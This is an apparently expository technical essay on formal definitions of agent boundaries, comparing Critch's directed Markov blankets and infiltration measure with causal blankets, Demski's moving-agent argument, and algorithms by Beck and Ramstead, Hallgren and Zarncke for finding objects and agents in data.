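For example, let $P$ and $E$ be independent fair coins, flipped again at every step. The next $V$ copies $E$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $P$ otherwise, regardless of $A$. Infiltration is then the uncertainty about the next $V$ given $P$ alone, minus the uncertainty given both $P$ and $E$. The binary entropy $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event of probability $x$ occurs.

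If we know only $P$, the next $V$ will differ from it with probability $\varepsilon/2$, because $V$ has to copy $E$ and $E$ has to differ from $P$. The uncertainty is $h(\varepsilon/2)$. If we know both coins, there is no uncertainty when they match, and the uncertainty is $h(\varepsilon)$ when they differ, which is half the time. So

$$\text{Infil} = h(\varepsilon/2) - \tfrac12 h(\varepsilon).$$

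With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits.

| $\varepsilon$ | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the interior learns only from the passive boundary, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it ignores the boundary and copies the environment outright. For small $\varepsilon$ the leak is about $\varepsilon/2$ bits. The new $V$ gives $E$ away almost only when it disagrees with $P$. This happens with probability $\varepsilon/2$, and it then reveals $E$ completely. Exfiltration is zero throughout, since nothing in $V$ affects how the coins land. (If $P$ and $E$ always matched, infiltration would also be zero for every $\varepsilon$, so the measure depends on the distribution over histories as well as on the mechanism.)

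The test for a steady-state blanket gives different answers. By the time $V$ has copied $E$, the coin has landed again, so the present $V$ and the present $E$ are independent even at $\varepsilon = 1$. The test also fails in the other direction. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) explains that an agent may remember something about the world that it is not currently sensing or acting on. The memory is then correlated with the environment in a way that the present state of the boundary does not account for, which a steady-state blanket rules out. For example, if the environment is a coin that landed long ago and $V$ still stores the result, infiltration is zero because $V$ already contains everything that $E$ could add.

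| Case | $I(V;E \mid A,P)$ at one moment | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ copies $E$ directly, and the coin then lands again | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $V$ remembers a coin that no longer moves | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In both cases infiltration gives the answer we would want from a test of whether the outside is getting past the boundary.

It is riskier to read the number as the amount of information that travelled from $E$ to $V$. Infiltration resembles transfer entropy, introduced by Schreiber in *Measuring Information Transfer*, which measures how much one process's past helps to predict another process whose own past is known. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) object that such measures do not track flow. In their counterexample, put in the notation used here, the interior becomes 1 when the coins $P$ and $E$ differ and 0 when they match. Infiltration is then a full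 bit. But $E$ alone gives no information about the next $V$, and swapping the roles of $E$ and $P$ in the calculation gives a full bit for $P$ as well. Since $V$ holds only one bit, that bit belongs to the two coins jointly. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) calls this synergistic flow and shows that transfer entropy does not separate it from intrinsic flow, which occurs when the target copies the source.

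This does little to weaken infiltration as a test of boundaries. In the counterexample, the interior depends directly on the environment, so the forbidden arrow is present and the measure correctly detects it.

### Time steps and empty patches

Critch mentions that a later version could include a parameter for the length of a time step, but does not think it crucial. A variation on the coins suggests that it is. Let $E$ be a fresh coin at every step, let the next $P$ copy $E$, and let the next $V$ copy $P$. All influence passes through $P$, so infiltration is zero and the boundary is perfect. If we record the same system only at every second step, the coin passes through $P$ and reaches $V$ within one recorded step. Infiltration is then 1 bit, and the system has no boundary.

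The steps therefore need to be shorter than the time a signal takes to cross the boundary. But short steps make perfect boundaries too easy to find. In the grid world of Lewandowski and colleagues, cells directly affect only their neighbours. Any square at least five cells wide can be divided into an outermost ring $P$, the next ring $A$, and the remaining cells $V$. No cell in $V$ or $A$ touches $E$, and no cell in $P$ or $E$ touches $V$, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. This is true even of squares with nothing in them, much as the empty disks in Pearson's simulation had blankets. Critch's informal requirement that the viscera mainly control $A$ and the environment mainly controls $P$ might exclude some squares, but neither formula includes it. Leakage can count against a proposed boundary, but low leakage is not enough to identify an organism, so the definition has to rely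 on the clause about decisions for that.

### Why the blanket has a direction

An ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric, because exchanging $V$ and $E$ doesn't change the condition. Critch thinks decision theory needs to distinguish the part of the boundary through which an agent acts from the part through which it perceives, and he calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". Using two numbers also distinguishes two ways a boundary can fail. A scanner that reads a person's thoughts without altering them causes only exfiltration. A magnetic pulse that changes brain activity through the skull causes infiltration, because it bypasses the senses. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant connects keeping information in with privacy, and keeping outside control out with free will.

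After drafting his definition, Critch found an almost identical four-part division in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He accepts their division but rejects their assumption that the system minimises free energy, for three reasons. First, many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising anything. Second, organisms can bargain with each other to save energy and spend it on their own goals, which a theory in which they only minimise energy leaves out. Third, he thinks organisms are more likely to exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they minimise surprise.

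These objections vary in strength. The objection about bargaining appears to treat free energy as a physical resource, whereas variational free energy is a statistical quantity. A defender can also answer the objection about settling for good enough, since the free energy principle claims only that a system behaves as if it were minimising something, and an organism with modest aims might still fit that description. The disagreement about why organisms exist is more fundamental, because it concerns whether a living system preserves a set of probable states or a way of making decisions.

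### Garrabrant's objections

In a long comment on the post, Garrabrant credits Critch with showing him that he had made an important mistake by thinking of boundaries as symmetric between inside and outside. He also wishes the model were different in several ways, but says he does not know how to make most of these changes.

Garrabrant would prefer to say that the boundary belongs to both the agent and its environment. Suppose the world is a row of three cells, each on or off, and the middle cell is the boundary. If the middle cell counts as part of both sides, each side has four states, which would make sixteen combinations. The world has only eight states, because the two sides must agree about the middle. *Boundaries vs Frames* therefore builds the world one boundary state at a time. Each of the middle cell's two states allows two choices on the left and two on the right, which gives 2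 × (2 × 2) = 8. Critch's product $V \times B \times E$ gives the same number, so the dispute has little effect on the mathematics, and Garrabrant calls it a nitpick.

A more serious objection is Garrabrant's doubt that a boundary splits cleanly into active and passive features. He expects some features to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replies that an active feature may be a little passive, and vice versa. He suggests that one could list the boundary's fine-grained features and use the Shapley value to determine how much $V$ and $E$ each control each feature. $A$ and $P$ would then cover the boundary without overlapping.

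The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint payoff by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Critch does not say what the payoff should be, but information about a feature's next state is a natural choice. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent fair coins, and the feature copies $V$ with probability 0.9 and $E$ with probability 0.1. $V$ provides 0.714 bits about the feature alone and adds 0.758 bits if we already know $E$, so its share is 0.736 bits. $E$ provides 0.007 bits alone and adds 0.052 if we already know $V$, so its share is 0.030 bits. The feature goes into $A$ because $V$'s share is much larger.

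If the feature instead records whether the two coins differ, neither coin alone gives any information about it, but together they give 1 bit, and the Shapley value assigns half a bit to each. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) develops a variant that can also credit combinations of sources, and it assigns this bit to the pair. Garrabrant's worry about features that both sides control is therefore justified. A tie-breaking rule would still place the feature on one side, but the choice would reflect the rule rather than the system.

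The result also depends on how we describe the boundary. Suppose it consists of two bits, one of which copies $V$ at each step while the other copies $E$, and that $V$ and $E$ are fresh fair coins. With the first bit as $A$ and the second as $P$, exfiltration is zero. We could also describe the boundary by its first bit and whether its two bits differ, which loses no information. If this second feature is $P$, then $P$ depends on $V$ as well as $E$, and exfiltration rises to 1 bit. Critch acknowledges that the choice of fine-grained features is an open question, though his measure gives a reason to prefer the description that leaks less.

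Garrabrant also thinks it is wrong to treat $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ as physical nodes in a graph, and would define them as features of the world. He and Critch turned out to disagree little about this. Critch wants his concept to apply to social boundaries, which are hard to express in terms of particles, and under *Boundaries vs Frames* he proposed the word "part" for a piece of physical space and "factor" for a component of the world's state. Garrabrant agreed, and conceded that finite factored sets, his own mathematics of features, cannot yet represent the direction of information flow, so nodes are the only available way to state an important part of the definition.

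Garrabrant's last complaint is that Critch's system persists along a single line of moments. He distrusts linear models of time, especially in a definition of boundaries. He thinks time is mostly about screening off, since the present separates the past from the future, so a definition that starts with a timeline already assumes a good deal of screening. *Boundaries vs Frames* suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, but it proposes no replacement for linear time and allows that simple notions of time are better than saying nothing. The example with two clocks gives the complaint some support, because changing only the time steps changed the measured leak.

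### Building the boundary from influence

Garrabrant suggested an alternative to the active–passive split. The active boundary could be the smallest part that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive boundary the smallest part that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. Rosas and colleagues had already worked out a similar idea, which starts with two interacting processes, an agent $X$ and an environment $Y$, and builds the sensory and active variables from data.

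Rosas and colleagues find the active variable by comparing possible histories of $X$. Two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same prediction of $Y$'s next step, whatever $Y$'s own history has been. The active variable records only which class of equivalent histories has occurred. For a robot that affects its surroundings only through the position of its arm, all histories that end with the arm in the same position are equivalent, even if they leave the robot with different memories. The same procedure applied to the histories of $Y$ gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together form the *causal blanket*. Rosas and colleagues prove that it always exists and is unique up to relabelling, without assuming a steady state or even that the process is a Markov chain. If a system exactly obeys a discrete version of Friston's equations, and each permitted influence is really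 present, the procedure recovers $P$ and $A$.

A causal blanket lets no influence from the past bypass it, but it does so by expanding. In the first coin example, let $X$ be the interior $V$ and $Y$ be the pair $(P, E)$. The probability that the next $V$ is 1 depends on the coins as follows.

| $P$ | $E$ | Probability that the next $V$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | 0 | $1-\varepsilon$ |
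| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the four rows form two classes, and the sensory variable is just $P$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or even one in a million, all four predictions differ, so the sensory variable is the whole of $Y$. With Critch's measure, a tiny leak leaves the boundary where it was, while under the causal blanket definition anything with the faintest effect on the agent is one of its senses. Critch's description seems more useful for sunlight on a thermostat's casing.

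The procedure also takes the division into $X$ and $Y$ as given, and every such division has a causal blanket. To rank divisions, Rosas and colleagues look at what the blanket leaves out:

$$I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} \mid \text{the histories of } X \text{ and } Y).$$

If a new coin flip at each step determines the next state of both processes, the blanket is empty because no history predicts anything, but the processes still share one bit of information at every step. Infiltration and exfiltration are also zero, because they compare the next state of one side only with the present state of the other. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a large remainder may mean the observer is sampling too slowly, or that the system is so integrated that dividing it into agent and environment describes it badly. A small remainder is weaker evidence, because two rocks that never interact have a remainder of zero.

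### Separation as a matter of degree

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns a degree of separation to every point in space. In the letters used here, with $B$ for the whole blanket, the density at a point is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{I(V;E \mid B)}{I(V;E)}.$$

The measure is 1 if the blanket removes all dependence between inside and outside, and 0 if it removes none. To estimate it from data, Possati draws two circles around the point. Variables within the smaller circle are internal, those between the circles are the blanket, and the rest are external.

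A fraction like this makes systems easy to compare. The density is about 0.95 for the wall in the one-way chain, but only 0.19 for Pearson's spots with the concentrations at the edge as the blanket. With the flux as the blanket, the formula gives −0.73, because knowing the flux increased the dependence. Possati anticipates this and has the algorithm replace any value below 0.001 with 0.001. The flux then gets the same score as a blanket that doesn't change the dependence, which hides the most informative part of Pearson's result. An exploratory version of the theory also covers densities above 1, but the formula can't produce them, since mutual information is never negative.

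Density has no direction, and it compares inside and outside at a single moment, so it has the same problem with memories. It also depends on the two radii and gives a value to every point, whether or not anything is there. Possati treats density as a modelling tool and takes no position on whether it is a real property of space.

Dividing the infiltration by the total incoming information gives a fraction without these drawbacks. In the coin example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two coins together supply 0.766 bits about the next $V$, of which 0.714 come from $P$ alone and 0.052 are infiltration. About 7% of the incoming information therefore bypasses the boundary. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1 because the two amounts add up to the total.

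If we measure leakage as Critch does, an agent can take in information through a boundary that does not leak. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the interior takes in a full bit at every step, all of it through $P$, and the leak is zero. So on this measure real boundaries need not leak, although *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* holds that they must because an agent behind a perfect one could not learn or communicate. Nor does a need for leaks follow from Possati's argument that agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they are more strongly coupled to their surroundings.

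## Agents that move, and how to find them in data

A grasshopper moves and gradually replaces the material it is made of, so a Markov blanket can serve as its boundary only if the blanket follows both changes. Clark assumes in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that organisms' blankets do shift in this way. In the 2023 post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski argues that they cannot, and credits the argument to his fellow researcher Sam Eisenstat. Demski's main target is Critch's definition.

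### An agent that hops

In a simple example, an agent moves along a strip of numbered cells, each of which is lit or dark at random at every time step. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell to the right if its cell is lit or one to the left if it is dark, so at time 1 it is in cell 4 or cell 2 with equal probability. The causal graph of this world has one node for each cell at each time. A *structural blanket* is a fixed set of nodes that cuts such a graph in two.

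A structural blanket can enclose an agent that stays still, and also one that moves right at every step whatever happens, because the modeller can put cell 3 inside at time 0, cell 4 at time 1, and so on. For the agent that follows the light, every choice of cells at time 1 is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

| Cells inside at time 1 | If the agent hops left | If the agent hops right |
|---|---|---|
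| Cell 2 | Correct | Agent left out, empty cell included |
| Cell 4 | Agent left out, empty cell included | Correct |
| Both | Empty cell included | Empty cell included |
| Neither | Agent left out | Agent left out |

The problem gets worse with time. After $n$ hops the agent may be in any of $n+1$ cells. To be sure of containing the agent from the start to the tenth hop, a set must include 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 nodes, and the agent occupies only 11 of them in any one history.

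Whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the probability distribution over all histories, so it doesn't help to look at which way the agent went in one of them. Once we know everything that happened in one history, no uncertainty remains, so all conditional mutual information is zero and any set of nodes qualifies as a blanket.

Demski considers solving this by giving the graph a node for each moment of the agent's life, wherever the agent is. A fixed set of nodes then works, but only because the modeller found the agent before drawing the graph. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* retells the argument using a grasshopper that may jump in either of two directions, and mentions that three other alignment researchers strongly disagree with the argument.

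### Blankets that follow the agent

John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. In his view, any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another can be a blanket, even if it doesn't correspond to a set of nodes. Demski himself gave examples, including the skin's surface temperature and the light falling on it. These are complicated functions of the underlying physics because the skin may be anywhere, but they are still random variables.

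On the strip, let $P$ be the brightness of the agent's current cell, and let the agent's memory $V$ copy $P$. Suppose that at time 1, when the agent is in cell 2 or cell 4, we want to predict the next $V$.

| What we know | Remaining uncertainty about the next $V$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Brightness of cell 2 | 0.811 bits |
| Brightness of cells 2 and 4 | 0.5 bits |
| Brightness wherever the agent is | 0 bits |

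If we know only cell 2, we predict $V$ correctly three times in four, because we are always right when the agent is there and right half the time by luck when it isn't. If we know both cells, we are unsure only when they differ, which happens half the time. In both cases, learning the agent's location from the rest of the world could remove all the uncertainty, so neither set of cells screens off the memory, but the moving variable $P$ does.

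Critch's definition allows such variables. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes the word "dynamic" in a longer name for the concept, and its four factors are features of the world's state. A moving agent can satisfy the definition if we bend a strip of five cells into a ring, so that it has no ends. At each step, the memory $V$ copies $P$, a bit $A$ that controls the legs copies $V$, and the agent hops in the direction that $A$ gives. There are 5 positions, 32 patterns of light, and two values each for $V$ and $A$, which makes 640 states. We can also describe these states by $V$, $A$, $P$ and an environment $E$, which consists of the agent's position and the brightness of the other four cells, listed by their distance from the agent. This description loses nothing, since it also has 2 × 2 × 2 × (5 × 16) = 640 states. The next $V$ and $A$ depend only on $P$ and $V$, and $V$ affects the outside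 only through $A$, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

This description makes the agent's position part of its environment. That is odd, but it fits Critch's criteria, because the position affects the memory only through what the agent senses.

Demski accepted Wentworth's reply and added a note to the post saying that the argument had relied on the unnecessary assumption that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Demski reports that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" but thought further questions followed.

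### Where the agent is, and what counts as an input

Wentworth then raised an objection to his own position. Presumably we can't know which function of the variables is the agent's blanket unless we have already found the agent. Demski was not convinced, since a person can know the temperature and lighting of some skin without knowing where the skin is.

They are each right about something different. On the strip, learning that $P$ is lit leaves the agent equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 4, as Demski says. But to calculate $P$ from the cells we need a formula such as

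$$P = \sum_i o_i\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if cell $i$ is lit and $o_i$ is 1 if the agent is in it. Anyone who can write down $o_i$ already has a way to recognise the agent. Pearson's program in the Gray–Scott test, for instance, had to outline each spot before it could measure what the edge screened off.

We could instead search all possible functions of the cells for ones that screen. A strip of five cells has only 32 subsets, but it also has 32 possible patterns of light, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, yes-or-no functions of those patterns. Screening is also too easy for an arbitrary function. The interior $V$ is a perfect blanket for itself, because once we know $V$ there is nothing left to learn about it. Wentworth still thinks agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he concedes that the simplest version of the idea "is missing some piece" about the agent's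 location.

Demski also asks whether an arbitrary variable keeps the causal direction that inputs and outputs need. It doesn't always. In the original example, the agent hops right exactly when its cell is lit, so the direction of its hop reveals what it sensed and screens off the memory just as well as $P$ does. But the hop is an effect of what the agent sensed, so pushing the agent to the right by hand wouldn't change its memory of the light.

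*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* describes a general puzzle about what it means to intervene on an abstraction, and the puzzle applies to intervening on $P$. We can make $P$ lit by shining a lamp on the agent's cell or by lighting the whole strip. Both have the same effect on the agent, but only lighting the whole strip affects another creature three cells away.

A commenter on Demski's post proposed using causal abstraction to deal with this. In causal abstraction, a simple causal model summarises a detailed one, and interventions on the detailed model correspond to interventions on the simple one. *Abstracting Causal Models* defines several versions of this relation. The version it presents as most useful in practice sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each summary variable from its own group. A moving skin does not fit this version,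 because the brightness of cell 4 belongs to the skin in one history and to the environment in another. The weaker versions do not require fixed groups, so one of them might work.

Eisenstat's argument therefore rules out fixed sets of places and times as the boundary of a responsive agent, but not general blankets or Critch's definition. Of the two remaining problems, the causal one looks easier. Once we have a candidate input, we can intervene on it and see whether the interior changes. To find that candidate, we need a way to choose among billions of functions, which the definition of a blanket does not provide.

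### Labels that change over time

Beck joined the discussion of Demski's post with a comment that blankets can move and can allow for exchanges of matter. Since every node has a blanket, he argues, a blanket alone does not define an object, and what defines it is how the blanket behaves over time. He also claims that the intersection of several nodes' blankets is always a blanket. Another commenter answered with a three-by-three grid whose arrows run right and down. The blankets of the two top corners share only the node between them, and that node cannot screen the corners from the rest of the grid, because each corner also drives the node below it. (The union of the two blankets does screen them.)

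The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm that Beck and Ramstead later published in 2025. They note that finding even fixed blankets is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, and that the number of candidates grows very rapidly with the number of parts. So to choose among the candidates, they look only for blankets that lead to a simple description of the whole system.

The data are measurements $y_i(t)$ of many small elements, such as the balls in a toy or points along a fuse. The model has three parts.

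At each moment, each element is labeled outside ($E$), boundary ($B$) or inside ($V$). Labels can change from one step to the next, but never directly between outside and inside. A nutrient molecule that enters a cell, for example, has to spend at least one step as part of the boundary.

A few large-scale variables summarise each of the three regions. They change over time according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} E' \\ B' \\ V' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} * & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \\ 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} E \\ B \\ V \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise},$$

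where a prime marks the next step and the algorithm has to estimate the starred blocks. The two zeros prevent the outside and the inside from affecting each other directly, which is a weaker condition than a true blanket, as the symmetric wall showed.

Finally, an element's label determines which large-scale variables drive its measurements. If a point on the fuse is inside the flame, its temperature depends on $V$ plus noise, not on $E$ or $B$. A label can have several "roles", each with its own relation between the large-scale variables and the measurements. This matters for a fuse because its burnt and unburnt parts are both outside the flame but look very different.

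The labels, the large-scale variables and the coefficients are all unknown, and each would be fairly easy to estimate if we knew the others. Beck and Ramstead use *variational inference*, which replaces the true probability distribution over the unknowns with a simpler one, $q$, that treats these three groups as independent. The algorithm begins with a guess and then repeats three steps:

1. Given the current labels, estimate the paths of the large-scale variables.
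2. Given those paths, revise the labels. An element becomes more likely to be inside if $V$ predicts its measurements better than $E$ and $B$ do, and if it is probably inside or on the boundary just before and after.
3. Given both, revise the coefficients.

Each revision is meant to raise a score $\mathcal{L}(q)$, which satisfies

$$\log p(y) = \mathcal{L}(q) + D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

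The left side is the log-probability of the data under the model and does not depend on $q$. A higher score therefore means a smaller KL divergence between $q$ and the true distribution over the unknowns. The score also favours parsimony by penalising complexity that the data don't justify. Because the procedure can get stuck at a poor solution, Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times on each system and keep the result with the highest score.

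### What the labels picked out

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. In three of them they looked for a single object.

| System | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls at the moment of collision | Balls more or less at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | Moving balls on one side | Balls more or less at rest | Moving balls on the other side |
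| Burning fuse | Burning zone | Its front and back edges | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | The point near the left lobe | The point in transition | The point near the right lobe |

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When one swings in and hits the row, the ball at the far end swings out. An older method, which uses the forces between balls and gives each ball a fixed label, finds an object centred on the middle ball however many balls are swinging. The new algorithm gives balls that move together the same label. Its two usual results match two ways people see the toy, as a single pendulum or as two groups of balls that interact. In the first, the object persists while the balls that make it up change, and most of the time no ball is on the boundary. Both divisions do well, which suggests that parsimony shortens the list of candidates without always reducing it to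 one.

The fuse is the clearest success. Critics had said that a Markov blanket could not describe a flame, because a flame keeps moving into new material. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along each fuse. The labels followed the flame, and when one flame went out, its inside and boundary labels disappeared. The inside variable tracked the heat released, while the environment variable tracked the flame's position best, much as the hopping agent's position belonged to $E$. Some runs instead labelled the burnt section as the object and the burning zone as its boundary, but these had lower scores.

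The Lorenz attractor is harder to count as a success. It is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two lobes and switches between them irregularly. With only one point, nothing is inside anything else, and the three labels mark stages in the point's motion. Beck and Ramstead describe the result as an object that changes identity when it crosses a boundary. The same algorithm thus finds both the edge of a flame and a "boundary" between two kinds of behaviour, and a reader cannot tell from the labels alone which it has found.

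The last simulation, a version of Particle Lenia, contains particles that attract and repel each other depending on distance. They begin in a random arrangement and form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating tails. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, the simple membrane, the membrane with tails, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the nucleus from the membrane without help, but it counted one membrane as two objects because the membrane's behaviour changed. Eight particles that drift between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. No single label covered the whole cell, whose boundary a biologist would probably look for first.

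The modeller must still choose the measurements, the maximum number of objects, how many numbers summarise each region, and how many roles each label may have, and must assume that the large-scale dynamics are linear. In the cell simulation, Beck and Ramstead allowed only one role per label to bias the algorithm towards compact objects. They judged the results mainly by their agreement with human intuition.

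They also warn against using the fitted model for prediction. Its dynamics are linear, so it treats any non-linear effect as noise. Their general theory lets the boundary variables influence how labels change, but the version they tested does not, so without new data the labels soon become uninformative.

The algorithm shows that one can find a moving boundary without specifying its location in advance. But it finds *things*, whether or not they are agents, so it treats a flame the same way as a bacterium. Beck and Ramstead do not claim more than that. They consider a label good if it makes observations easier to predict and compress, and they give it no special metaphysical status.

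### Grouping variables by shared information

A simpler approach groups variables that share a lot of information. In *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, Hallgren draws a graph whose nodes are the variables and weights the edge between each pair by their mutual information. A *minimum cut* divides the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the smallest possible total weight. A standard algorithm finds this cut quickly, without searching through sets of variables.

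Hallgren's example is a cell with three internal variables ($X_1$ to $X_3$), two in the membrane ($X_4$ and $X_5$) and three outside ($X_6$ to $X_8$). Cutting between the membrane and the outside removes edges totalling 2.0 bits, and cutting between the interior and the membrane removes 2.4. (Hallgren gives 1.8 and 2.2, but each sum omits a 0.2-bit edge listed in his table.) The first is the minimum cut, and Hallgren identifies the membrane as the Markov blanket.

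Finding a minimum cut is a different problem from finding a blanket, although Hallgren claims they are the same. The cut only divides the variables into two groups and puts the membrane with the interior. Hallgren identifies $X_4$ and $X_5$ as the blanket because their edges cross the cut. But edges of all three outside variables cross it too, so by that rule the entire environment would also be a blanket.

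More seriously, the weights ignore what we might know about other variables. In the thermostat example, a cut between temperature and heat would count all the information they share, even though the signal screens it off. The weights can also miss a dependence that appears only when another variable is known. In Hallgren's table, no internal variable shares any information with an outside variable, yet both kinds are correlated with $X_4$. The natural explanation is that $X_4$ responds to both sides. If so, knowing $X_4$ would tend to make them dependent, as with the two coins. A low-weight cut is a reasonable first candidate for a boundary, but a separate test has to confirm it.

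Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which he released in December 2025, adds such a test. The project's aim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* (2026), is to find agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance, partly so that regulators can detect them whatever their designers call them. The program takes recordings of many unlabelled variables and discards those that hardly change. It then sorts the rest into $N$ clusters by mutual information and checks whether each cluster satisfies

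$$I(V_{t+1}; E_{t+1} \mid V_t, P_t, A_t) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the leak that the user is willing to tolerate. If the check fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Once it succeeds, the program sorts each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

Like infiltration, the test does not count a stored memory as a leak, but it fails to detect a leak that infiltration detects. If $V$ copies a coin in the environment that is flipped again at every step, the next $V$ holds the old result and the next $E$ holds the new one. The two results share no information, so the cluster passes the test.

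Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment and found that agents that interact or share resources soon merge into one. Suppose two thermostats heat the same room. Each affects the air that the other senses, so with a small $\varepsilon$ neither passes as a separate agent. When the test fails, the program uses fewer clusters, which makes a merger more likely, and a single cluster containing everything passes automatically because nothing is left outside. A larger $\varepsilon$ would keep the thermostats separate but would also accept worse boundaries. Zarncke concludes that an effective agent's boundary lies where the agent can make good use of inputs and outputs, and we cannot locate that boundary from the size of the leak.

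The program also misplaces variables that rarely change. An emergency switch that is on in one recording out of a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so it cannot share more information than that with any other variable. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the test cannot detect where the switch belongs, however important the switch is when someone uses it. Zarncke had to redesign his simulated agents to avoid rare changes.

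None of this handles movement yet. The program assigns each variable to one cluster for the whole recording, so it would run into Eisenstat's problem on the strip of cells. Zarncke suggests first finding quantities that stay with an agent as it moves, perhaps with neural networks that learn to pick out objects, but he has not built this step. He also says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

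The program makes a different kind of error with identical agents. If several solar panels in different places respond to sunlight in exactly the same way, it counts them as one agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense, and it does as a summary of the recordings. But if someone shaded one panel, its output would fall while the others carried on as before. Passive recordings can't reveal this unless a cloud happens to shade one panel. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead base their method for discovering agents on interventions.

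## Intervention and local computation as starting points

Shading one solar panel reveals a difference that does not show up in recordings of identical panels. Measures of leakage have the same weakness as the recordings. Critch's infiltration is the information that the environment adds to a prediction of the next viscera and active boundary, so it depends on how much the environment varies as well as on how the system works. Suppose the interior copies the environment at every step, so the boundary keeps nothing out. If the environment is a coin that is flipped at every step and lands heads with probability $q$, infiltration equals the coin's entropy, $h(q)$.

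| Probability of heads | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0 |

The mechanism is the same in every row. If the coin never lands heads, the measured leak is zero, even though heads would directly affect the interior.

Critch's definition partly answers this. His world state contains every detail, so the true distribution over histories already includes every disturbance that occurs naturally. But anyone who applies the measure has to choose a distribution. In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, some patterns, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel. If the chosen histories contain only a lone glider crossing empty space, hardly anything varies, and many ways of dividing the world leak almost nothing. If they also contain bullets that could break the glider, scarce food and other patterns, fewer divisions score well by accident.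 We could also give most of the weight to starting conditions arranged so precisely that everything decays into noise. That seems wrong, presumably because no stable process in such a world would produce those conditions. But this reason depends on a causal model of the world, which a distribution alone doesn't provide.

With a causal model, we can set the environment by hand. We hold $V$, $A$ and $P$ at chosen values, set $E$ to one value and then to another, and compare

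$$P\big(V', A' \mid \mathrm{do}(V, A, P, E = e_1)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad P\big(V', A' \mid \mathrm{do}(V, A, P, E = e_2)\big).$$

Here a prime marks the next step, and "do" marks values that an experimenter sets. If the two distributions ever differ, the environment affects the interior or the active boundary without going through $P$. Suppose, as before, that the interior copies $E$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $P$ otherwise. If we hold $P$ at 0 and switch $E$ from 0 to 1, the probability that $V$ is 1 at the next step rises from 0 to $\varepsilon$, however rarely $E$ changes on its own. The test also works when $P$ and $E$ always match without intervention, because we can set them to different values.

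How often each state of the environment occurs no longer matters, but the range of states we allow does. Almost any boundary fails if we can heat the surroundings to the temperature of the sun, so someone still has to choose that range.

Intervention doesn't solve the problem of empty patches, because in a world with local rules, a thick enough ring of cells around any patch also passes the intervention test. A bullet that destroys a glider still has to cross the ring first, so it causes no leak in any single step. Firing bullets at a pattern tests whether it survives, which is a separate property from being sealed.

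### Agents that would act differently

Intervention can also show whether a system responds to the consequences of its own outputs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm qualifies if it would change its price on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Laurent Orseau and others had proposed that a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

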